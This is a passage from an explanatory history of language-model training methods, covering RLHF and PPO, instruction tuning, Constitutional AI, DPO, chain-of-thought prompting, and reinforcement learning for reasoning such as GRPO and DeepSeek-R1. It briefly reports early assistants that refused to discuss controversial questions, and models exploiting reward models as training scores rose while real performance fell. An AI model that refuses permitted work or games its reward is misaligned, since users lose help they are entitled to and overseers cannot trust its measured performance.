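The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. Suppose the model gave a word a probability of 0.10 and wrote it, and the answer turned out better than expected. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing until the next batch. If the answer was worse than expected, lowering the probability below 0.08 adds nothing either. The limit applies only to changes that look like improvements. If an adjustment makes a good word less likely, the objective still falls by the full amount, which pushes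 training to correct the mistake.

On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best result of any run. Without clipping or any other limit, the average was −0.39. Christiano and colleagues had used an older method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), for their robots. TRPO also limited the size of each change, but Schulman and colleagues could get the same stability with much simpler code.

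### What InstructGPT achieved

In 85 percent of comparisons, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples to help it follow instructions, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

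Reinforcement learning lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-word prediction into the third step. InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

Most of the people who judged the results were contractors whose preferences had shaped the model, so OpenAI hired a second group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first did. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the preferences of a particular group of contractors and researchers, who agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time.

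InstructGPT, developed by OpenAI alone, demonstrated training from human feedback at scale. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used much the same procedure.

### Instruction tuning at Google and BigScience

Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google Research found that a model could learn to follow instructions without reinforcement learning or new human judgments. They called their method instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which appeared six months before the InstructGPT paper.

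Researchers had already collected many labelled datasets for tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. The Google team rewrote more than 60 of them as instructions with correct answers, then fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the result. They tested this model, FLAN, on types of task they had left out of its training. When neither model had examples in its prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On six, FLAN beat GPT-3 by a large margin even when only GPT-3 had examples. Instruction tuning thus removed much of the need to show a model examples of each new task.

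A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson, Raffel et al., 2021) introduced a similar model called T0. T0 came from BigScience, a year-long project to study large models in public, outside the big technology companies. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face started the project, which grew to 600 researchers from more than 250 institutions. The contributors wrote several differently worded instructions for each dataset. According to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023), T0 outperformed models up to 16 times its size on several standard datasets.

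OpenAI compared these approaches with its own by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data. On its customers' prompts, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 percent of the time and to the T0 version 79 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this partly to a difference in tasks. Classification and question answering dominate public datasets because they are easy to mark automatically, but they made up only about 18 percent of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. The comparison favoured OpenAI, since InstructGPT had trained on prompts from the same source. The two approaches are easy to combine, because the first step of InstructGPT's training is a form of instruction tuning that uses answers people wrote for the purpose.

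### Constitutional AI at Anthropic

Anthropic also trained its first assistants with RLHF. Its contractors rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the assistants often refused to discuss controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation. Correcting this with RLHF would have required collecting new comparisons. It was also hard to tell what the model was learning from tens of thousands of comparisons.

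In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgments of harm with about ten written principles, which they called a constitution. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it harmful requests. In one example, a user asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommended an app. The researchers then told the assistant to criticize its answer, and it identified an invasion of privacy. When they told it to rewrite the answer, it advised against the plan. After several rounds with different principles, the researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the final answers.

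The second stage resembles RLHF. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices, mixed with human comparisons of helpfulness, trained the reward model for reinforcement learning. The general name for this method is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

People who compared the finished assistants judged the new one less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained with human feedback. The evaluators were told to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless, which favored the new method. Bai and colleagues say their method only partly replaces RLHF, since they kept human judgments for helpfulness. They also admit they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

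One remaining advantage is that people can read the principles. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) treats this as one of the main differences from other methods. Anthropic published the constitution for its Claude models in May 2023, while the human comparisons behind most other models stayed private.

### Direct preference optimization at Stanford

RLHF with PPO is cumbersome. It typically involves four networks: the model being trained, the starting model, the reward model and one that predicts the reward so that PPO can calculate advantages. The model being trained also has to write new answers throughout training, which takes a lot of computation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. All six authors were at Stanford, and one also listed the research institute CZ Biohub.

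They began with a known result about the reward and drift penalty that RLHF uses. The model that strikes the best balance between them is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp[r(x, y)/β] / Z(x)

In other words, it takes the starting probability of each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z(x) scales the results so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because there are far too many possible answers. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

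r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), which cancels out. The probability that a person prefers one answer to the other then depends only on how much more or less likely each answer has become since the start of training, which is easy to compute.

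Suppose β is 0.5. Before training, neither answer's probability has changed, so the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer four times as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, the formula gives the preferred answer a 74 percent chance and the loss falls to 0.30. Training can therefore adjust the language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, much as in supervised fine-tuning.

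On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time and PPO's better about 57 percent of the time. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. These tests used models with at most 6 billion parameters, and most of the scoring relied on GPT-4, whose judgments varied with the wording of the question.

Training on a fixed set of comparisons can also give worse results than collecting new ones during training. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that new comparisons prevented strange behaviour. In 2019, judges preferred Reddit summaries from an OpenAI model trained with new comparisons 71 percent of the time over summaries from one trained without them. Rafailov and colleagues left open how their method would compare with a separate reward model on unfamiliar material, although it did better than PPO in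 a first test on news articles.

The Stanford team could simplify the companies' method without paying for large collections of human judgments because the companies had made their data public. Its summary experiments used comparisons published by OpenAI, and its dialogue experiments used 170,000 conversations released by Anthropic.

### What developers still use

DeepSeek trained the specialist models for V4 in the same order as InstructGPT, with fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The biggest change is in the source of the reward, which has shifted from human preferences toward automatic checks. These checks work for mathematics and code but not for qualities such as tact in a condolence letter, so developers still need some measure of preference for much of what people ask.

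PPO remains a starting point for newer algorithms. DeepSeek's GRPO is a variant that drops the network for predicting rewards, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative to PPO's clipping rule. Developers of the leading closed models have not disclosed how much those models now depend on human comparisons, AI comparisons or DPO.

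## Who discovered chain-of-thought prompting?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers and, unlike RLHF, involves no training. Google researchers published the method under that name in January 2022. Researchers at DeepMind, Oxford, OpenAI, MIT and Google had already published parts of the idea, and people playing a text adventure game seem to have noticed the effect in GPT-3 in 2020.

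### How written steps help

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt first showed the model a solved problem about tennis balls. The model wrongly answered 27 when the solved problem gave only its answer, but when the solved problem also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

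Writing out the steps helps partly because a transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. GPT-3 performs about 350 billion operations per token, two for each parameter, whether the problem takes one step or ten. If it writes 40 tokens of working before the answer, it performs about 14 trillion more operations.

The written steps also store partial results. Once the model has written "3", attention can retrieve that number for the next calculation, which gets a full pass through the layers. A model that answers immediately has to fit both calculations into a single pass. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page by the essayist Gwern Branwen, compares the output text to working memory. Gwern speculates that models don't show their working by default because people rarely do so in the text models learn to imitate.

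He also offers a simple model of why easier steps matter. An error in any step spoils the final answer, so the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a model gets each of five steps right 90 percent of the time, it gets the whole problem right 59 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it gets the problem right 95 percent of the time, and at 60 percent, which might describe a much smaller model, only 8 percent.

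Wei and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone could explain the improvement. They had models write a row of dots, as long as the equation for the problem, before answering. The models did about as well as when they answered directly, so the content of the steps mattered. But nobody had trained these models to calculate while writing dots, so the test doesn't show that computation without words is useless in general. Writing the steps after the answer didn't help either. If the steps had worked only by helping the model recall relevant knowledge, their position should have mattered less.

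### Rationales, GSM8K and scratchpads

In 2017, a month before the transformer paper appeared, Wang Ling and three colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Oxford trained a network to write out its working on algebra word problems. An answer alone gives a network little guidance about which operations lead to it, so their paper, *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, introduced a dataset of 100,000 examples with "rationales", which explain in words and formulas how to reach the answer in small steps. The researchers had to train their network from scratch on this data, and good rationales are expensive to collect.

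OpenAI applied the same idea to a pre-trained model. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, which became a standard test. It contains 8,500 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The problems are conceptually simple, but even the largest models did poorly on them. GPT-3 solved 33 percent after fine-tuning on the solutions. The researchers then trained a second model, a verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. When GPT-3 wrote many solutions to each problem and the researchers kept the one the verifier ranked highest, the score rose to 55 percent.

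The closest precursor came from Google and MIT about two months before the chain-of-thought paper. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained transformers to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" for tasks such as long addition and predicting a program's output. To add 29 and 57, for example, a model can write that 9 + 7 is 16, keep the 6, carry the 1, and then write that 2 + 5 + 1 is 8, which gives 86. Scratchpads greatly improved performance. The researchers also found that models could use scratchpads after seeing a few examples in the prompt, without extra training.

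Surveys disagree about how different scratchpads were from chain-of-thought prompting. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes that Nye and colleagues used scratchpads both with and without fine-tuning, but concentrated on programs. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two more sharply, arguing that a scratchpad keeps earlier results for reuse while a chain of thought merely lists them in order. That distinction is weak, because in both cases the model can attend to everything it has already written. A better reason to treat chain-of-thought prompting as new is that it covered a wider range of tasks.

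### What AI Dungeon players found in 2020

According to Gwern, AI Dungeon players and early users of OpenAI's own service discovered in July 2020 that GPT-3 could solve arithmetic problems it usually failed if they set up a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. AI Dungeon is a game in which a language model continues a story that the player types, and its "Dragon" setting ran on GPT-3 in 2020. Gwern says that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the technique widely and that academic groups later rediscovered it.

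Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a short summary of an April 2026 article in *The Atlantic*, attributes the discovery of chain-of-thought prompting to users of the anonymous message board 4chan. It also names Zach Robertson, a computer enthusiast who independently wrote about breaking problems into steps for GPT-3.

Robertson's post, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, still exists, along with its readers' comments. He used AI Dungeon to ask GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers by repeatedly splitting off the first one. GPT-3 proposed a method but explained the first step badly, then did better when he prompted it again. He then used one session to return the first number in the list and another to keep a running total. The second session had trouble with large sums, and a full run needed two retries.

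Robertson's experiment differs from chain-of-thought prompting because he divided up the work and carried results between sessions himself. One commenter warned that people would be most impressed by examples in which the human's contribution was hardest to see. Another tried the opening question in AI Dungeon and got a useless answer, and Robertson replied that this commenter had probably given up too early. He also said the idea was not original and claimed only that his implementation was the first he knew of.

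Some of this knowledge became general advice. *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, a set of notes by a GPT-3 user, quotes Gwern's recommendation to turn a task into several steps of reasoning, such as a dialogue, because the network can do only a limited amount in one step. Researchers now give a similar explanation for why chain-of-thought prompting works.

These accounts are good evidence that hobbyists noticed the effect, and later experiments make it likely that it was real. It is hard to judge from the accounts how large or reliable the effect was, because nobody ran a fixed set of problems with and without the steps or counted the failures. It is also unclear whether the posts influenced the academic work. In their main text, Wei and colleagues credit the DeepMind, OpenAI and scratchpad papers for using intermediate steps, and don't mention AI Dungeon.

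### Google's chain-of-thought paper

The 2022 paper had nine authors, all on Google's Brain team. Three of them, Jason Wei, Maarten Bosma and Quoc Le, had also worked on FLAN, and Bosma had co-written the scratchpad paper. The acknowledgments thank four more of the scratchpad authors for helpful discussions, so the two teams were in close contact.

The researchers wrote out eight solved problems by hand, with the steps in ordinary English, and put them before each question in four of the five arithmetic tests. For the fifth, which used multiple-choice problems from the 2017 DeepMind and Oxford dataset, they used four examples from that dataset's training set. They tested five families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, with between about 350 million and 540 billion parameters, without fine-tuning any of them.

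On GSM8K, the largest PaLM model solved 17.9 percent of the problems when the examples in its prompt showed only answers, and 56.9 percent when they also showed the steps. That narrowly beat the 55 percent that OpenAI had reached with a fine-tuned GPT-3 and a verifier. PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. Prompting did take less effort, since OpenAI had needed thousands of worked solutions and a second trained model.

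The benefit appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. The largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, but on problems that needed only one step, scores rose little or fell.

Two other members of the team wrote their own versions of the steps, and the researchers also tried solutions drawn at random from GSM8K. Scores varied, but every version clearly beat examples without steps. The method also worked outside mathematics. With it, PaLM correctly judged whether statements about sports were plausible 95.4 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for an unaided sports enthusiast, but the gain was minimal on a test of everyday common sense.

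The researchers read 50 of LaMDA's solutions that ended in the right answer and found valid reasoning in all but two. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46 percent were nearly correct, with a minor mistake such as a calculation error or a missing step. Valid steps don't prove that the model used them to reach its answer. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes the science of AI reasoning as far from settled.

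Google gets credit for first stating the method because "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" described it in its general form: a few examples with steps in plain language, no training, and many kinds of task. The paper also demonstrated the method at scale. If the scratchpad paper were considered general enough, MIT would get a share of the credit, but most would still go to Google. Counting forum posts as well as papers would change the answer more, since the earliest claim would then belong to players of the game AI Dungeon, many of them anonymous.

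### Prompting without examples, and majority votes

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that even eight handwritten examples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question. Once the model had written its reasoning, they fed the question and the reasoning back to it with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. The University of Tokyo and Google share the credit for this work.

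Another Google paper, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), improved the method by running it many times on the same question and keeping the most common final answer. The reasoning can differ each time because models normally choose words with some randomness. If four of ten attempts at the apple problem end in 9 and the other six end in six different numbers, the method gives 9, although most attempts failed. Like OpenAI's verifier, this method chooses among many solutions, but it needs no second model and no additional training.

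Kojima and colleagues collected results for these methods, including some from the earlier Google papers. MultiArith is another set of school problems that take several steps.

| Prompt | InstructGPT, MultiArith | InstructGPT, GSM8K | PaLM, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| The same phrase, with voting | – | – | 70.1% |
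| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| Eight examples with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% | 56.9% |
| Eight examples with steps, with voting | – | – | 74.4% |

On both sets, the five-word phrase helped InstructGPT far more than eight examples without reasoning steps did. PaLM improved by a similar amount on GSM8K, so the effect did not depend on OpenAI's training. Examples with reasoning steps still helped more than the phrase.

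Some of the other gains were less solid. On questions about whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips, the phrase raised InstructGPT's score from 12.8 to 91.4 percent. But when the researchers changed how they asked for the final answer, the score without reasoning steps rose to 53.8 percent. On StrategyQA, a test of general knowledge and inference, the same change removed the gain. It made little difference on GSM8K, where the score without steps rose only from 10.4 to 12.5 percent.

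### What it took to find the method

Chain-of-thought prompting took very little effort to discover for anyone who already had a large model. Google's team wrote a handful of examples, Kojima and colleagues added a phrase to the prompt, and Robertson thought a patient reader could reproduce his results in an hour. It would have been difficult to discover without a large model, because a laboratory that tested written steps on a model with one billion parameters would probably have concluded that they made the answers worse.

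Very few organizations could train a large enough model, but OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3. Hobbyists used it through AI Dungeon and OpenAI's own service, which Kojima and colleagues also used for their GPT-3 experiments in 2022. Google's best results depended on its own model, PaLM. But chain-of-thought prompting also more than doubled the GSM8K score of the largest GPT model, so public access was enough to demonstrate the effect.

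Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the GPT-3 paper came out 19 months before Google's. In all that time, a released model could do much more than its developers had reported. He takes this to mean that nobody can reliably measure what a model can do before its release. The hobbyists had noticed the effect within about two months, though, so much of the delay came between noticing it and testing it properly. OpenAI had the model and thousands of worked solutions by October 2021, but the method it published still relied on fine-tuning and a verifier.

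Developers have since trained models to write out reasoning steps without a special prompt. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* says this training made step-by-step reasoning routine in most new models during 2025.

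## Who developed reinforcement learning for reasoning?

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, but it kept the method secret. In January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published methods that gave similar results. Researchers at University College London, DeepMind, Stanford and Google had earlier shown how a program can learn from its own successful attempts.

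### Learning from successful attempts

Human-written reasoning is expensive to collect, so developers can instead let a model attempt many problems and train it on the attempts that succeed. Game-playing programs learned this way first. In 2017 Anthony, Tian and Barber at University College London described "expert iteration", which they tested on the board game Hex. A fast network suggests moves, a slow search uses the suggestions to look ahead and find better ones, and the network then learns to imitate the search. The improved network makes the next search stronger. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used much the same loop that year.

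Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, brought the loop to reasoning in ordinary language. Their affiliations were Stanford and Google. They needed only questions with known answers and about ten examples of written reasoning:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The researchers discard the attempts that end in a wrong answer.
3. They fine-tune the original model on the remaining attempts, then repeat the process with the improved model.

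Zelikman and colleagues showed that this approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, so when it answered incorrectly, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and trained it on that reasoning as if there had been no hint.

They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It scored 72.5 percent on a test of everyday common sense, compared with 60.0 percent when they trained it to answer directly and 73.0 percent for a fine-tuned model 30 times as large. It solved only about 11 percent of the problems in GSM8K, OpenAI's set of school mathematics problems.

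### Feedback on each step

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Suppose a problem calls for 2 × 3 − 1 and the model writes 2 + 3. Both equal 5, so checking only the final answer would reward the mistake.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, using the same loop as STaR. The other learned to imitate human-written solutions. With majority voting, they got nearly the same share of answers wrong, 23.5 percent for the first and 22.3 percent for the second. But 19.8 percent of the first version's correct answers had a faulty step, compared with 11.4 percent of the second's. These last two figures are rough. The 19.8 percent could be anywhere from 7.9 to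 31.7 percent, depending on whether one or both human raters had to find a mistake.

The DeepMind team also paid people to mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, and used the marks to train a reward model that judged each step. This model was barely better at choosing among solutions than a reward model trained on final answers. The solutions it chose had wrong answers 14.1 percent of the time, compared with 14.8 percent for the other model.

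OpenAI published much stronger evidence of a benefit from step-level feedback in May 2023, six months after DeepMind's work. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 judgments of individual steps. Their step-level reward model picked a correct solution to 78 percent of a set of competition problems, compared with 72 percent for one trained on final answers. They used it only to choose among finished solutions, and did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them. *PRO-Step* (2026) names Lightman and colleagues as the first to show that checking steps improves mathematical reasoning, while *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites both the OpenAI and DeepMind teams.

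### What OpenAI announced and what it withheld

OpenAI announced o1 and released a preview version on 12 September 2024. It attributed the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning, which had taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one failed.

The main evidence came from AIME 2024, an American high school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 percent, and with a majority vote over 64 attempts it solved 83 percent. OpenAI also published two graphs showing that accuracy rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the amount of computation o1 used to answer. The graphs did not give the amounts of computation, but they showed developers two ways to improve a model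 besides more pre-training.

OpenAI did not disclose o1's algorithm, reward source, training data or size. It also hid o1's reasoning from users, who saw only a summary, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Many outside researchers guessed that o1 depended on step-level reward models or on a search through many possible next steps, in part because OpenAI had published work on such reward models.

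### How GRPO works

DeepSeek had published one part of the later public recipe seven months before o1. *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), written with Tsinghua and Peking universities, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that requires less compute. OpenAI had used PPO for InstructGPT.

PPO judges each answer against the prediction of a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without that network and compares several answers to the same question:

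1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. A reward model or an automatic check gives each answer a score, r.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The program makes every token of an answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. As in PPO, clipping limits each change, and a penalty keeps the model near a reference version.

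Suppose a box had three rows of four pencils and someone took two. The model answers the question four times, and only one answer is right:

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean (0.25) | Advantage (divided by 0.433) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 − 2 = 10 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 3 × 4 + 2 = 14 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 × 4 = 12 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The one correct answer gets three times the weight of each wrong answer. If three answers were correct, each would get 0.58 and the wrong one would get −1.73. If all four were correct or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing, so GRPO needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. Because all the tokens in an answer share one advantage, a mistaken step in a correct answer also becomes more probable. Training relies on mistaken steps leading to wrong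 answers more often than to correct ones.

In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also did better than a method that, like STaR, trained only on correct answers, which suggests that making wrong answers less likely helps. DeepSeek later reported that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantages over PPO are that it needs less memory and less tuning.

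### Verifiable rewards

The scores in *DeepSeekMath* came from a trained reward model, which is easier to exploit than an automatic check of the answer. In January 2024, a ByteDance paper, *ReFT*, used PPO to train models on math problems with a reward based on whether the final answer was correct.

In November 2024, *Tülu 3*, by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model received a fixed reward if its mathematics answer was correct or if it followed an instruction that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs, and no reward otherwise. This training was the last stage, after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. It added only modest gains and did not produce the long reasoning that o1 was known for. The team released its models,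 data and code.

### The R1-Zero experiment

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied verifiable rewards at a much larger scale. To train R1-Zero, the researchers started with the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3 and skipped supervised fine-tuning, because they suspected that human examples would limit the strategies the model could find.

DeepSeek instructed the model to write its reasoning before its answer. The model earned one reward if an automatic check found its answer correct and another for following this format. DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO adjusted its parameters. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The run used 512 chips for a little over eight days, and DeepSeek puts its cost at $202,000, excluding the cost of V3.

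R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent with majority voting. The 77.9 figure comes from the revised paper, while *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from the weeks after the release, gives the original 71.0 percent.

The model's reasoning also grew steadily longer, though no reward depended on length. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as common as the model began to re-examine its work. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek says the model developed these habits without being taught. However, the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, and both length and performance jumped then. Pre-training had also included a great deal of written reasoning, so the model did not have to develop these habits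 from nothing.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at writing and conversation. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to the pre-trained model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, which people and V3 had rewritten to be readable. It then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning on about 600,000 correct solutions and 200,000 examples of other tasks.

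In the last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also used reward models trained on preferences, but only for the final 400 steps. When it used them for longer, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training because it had no reliable way to check them automatically.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
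|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % correct | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025, problems solved out of 15 | 3.3 | – | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science, % correct | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces, programming contest rating | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests, % preferred | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 | – |

The o1 column shows scores for the December 2024 version. DeepSeek took most of them from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China. AIME 2025 is the fairest of these tests because the competition took place after R1's release. DeepSeek had removed training text that matched test questions, but acknowledges that its method could miss paraphrases of older questions.

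DeepSeek also tried step-level reward models and tree search, the two approaches outsiders had suspected were behind o1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, lists why DeepSeek abandoned them. With step-level reward models, steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and the model could too easily exploit the scores. Tree search, which had worked well in Go, required a network that could evaluate unfinished solutions, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough one.

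Moonshot AI released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on 20 January 2025, the same day as R1. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5 percent on AIME 2024 and could also reason about images. Moonshot used a different algorithm from R1's and penalized needlessly long answers, but it also didn't use step-level reward models or tree search. Neither company could have copied the other's paper, so their similar results are good evidence that a simple reward for correct answers is enough to train a reasoning model. R1 got far more attention, partly because anyone could download it.

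### Who gets the credit

OpenAI was first to show that reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning, and this helped its rivals even though OpenAI did not describe its method. DeepSeek and Moonshot knew that the goal was achievable, roughly what success looked like, and which tests to use. DeepSeek compares R1 with o1 throughout its results.

OpenAI's announcement, however, did not include enough detail for anyone to build a reasoning model. One of the more natural guesses about OpenAI's method led to step-level reward models, which DeepSeek tried and abandoned. The published recipes allowed universities and smaller companies to work on the method. A revised version of DeepSeek's paper passed peer review and appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote shortly after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas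 behind o1. He was claiming priority for OpenAI, but also conceding that DeepSeek had done real research of its own.

OpenAI therefore gets credit for demonstrating the method at scale, and DeepSeek and Moonshot share credit for publishing it first. Publication usually comes before such a demonstration, but here it came after. DeepSeek and Moonshot were first only if long, self-correcting reasoning counts as part of the method. If the method were simply reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, ByteDance's *ReFT* and the later *Tülu 3* would both have earlier claims. They are better treated as close precursors, along with STaR and DeepMind's 2022 paper, because none of them showed how to produce the long, self-correcting reasoning that made o1 important.

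### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own models, which OpenAI's terms of service prohibit. Bloomberg reported that in late 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, and that the researchers believed these people were linked to DeepSeek. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published evidence that outsiders could check.

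DeepSeek's revised paper states that V3's pre-training data came only from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but says that DeepSeek did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of pre-training. DeepSeek also told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. The paper's statement covers only pre-training, however. R1 also learned from V3's fine-tuning data, and V3 rewrote some of R1's training examples, so copied material could have entered by either route.

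Copying is a poor explanation for R1-Zero, however. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so there was little to copy, and R1-Zero had no fine-tuning stage in which to imitate it. Other groups have since trained different models in the same general way. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimates that one such run, on a small model from Mistral, took only 240 chip-hours. These runs show that the method works without DeepSeek's data, but they don't settle what DeepSeek did, since any model pre-trained on recent web pages may have absorbed some OpenAI output.

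### Refinements since R1

Because DeepSeek's method was public, others soon found faults in it. In March 2025 ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, which skips questions where the model's answers are all right or all wrong, since these provide no training signal under GRPO. It also allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely words, so that the model keeps trying new approaches. DAPO reached 50 percent on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, compared with 47 percent for DeepSeek's method on the same model with twice as many training steps.

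A team led by Sea AI Lab in Singapore found a bias in GRPO's original formula, which divides each answer's effect by its length. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one, so the model learns to write longer wrong answers. This bias may explain some of the growth in length that researchers had taken for deeper reasoning.

Alibaba's Qwen team published GSPO in July 2025 to make training more stable, especially for mixture-of-experts models. After an update, the router may send a token to different experts, which can change that token's probability abruptly. GSPO limits changes in the probability of the whole answer, which these jumps affect less.

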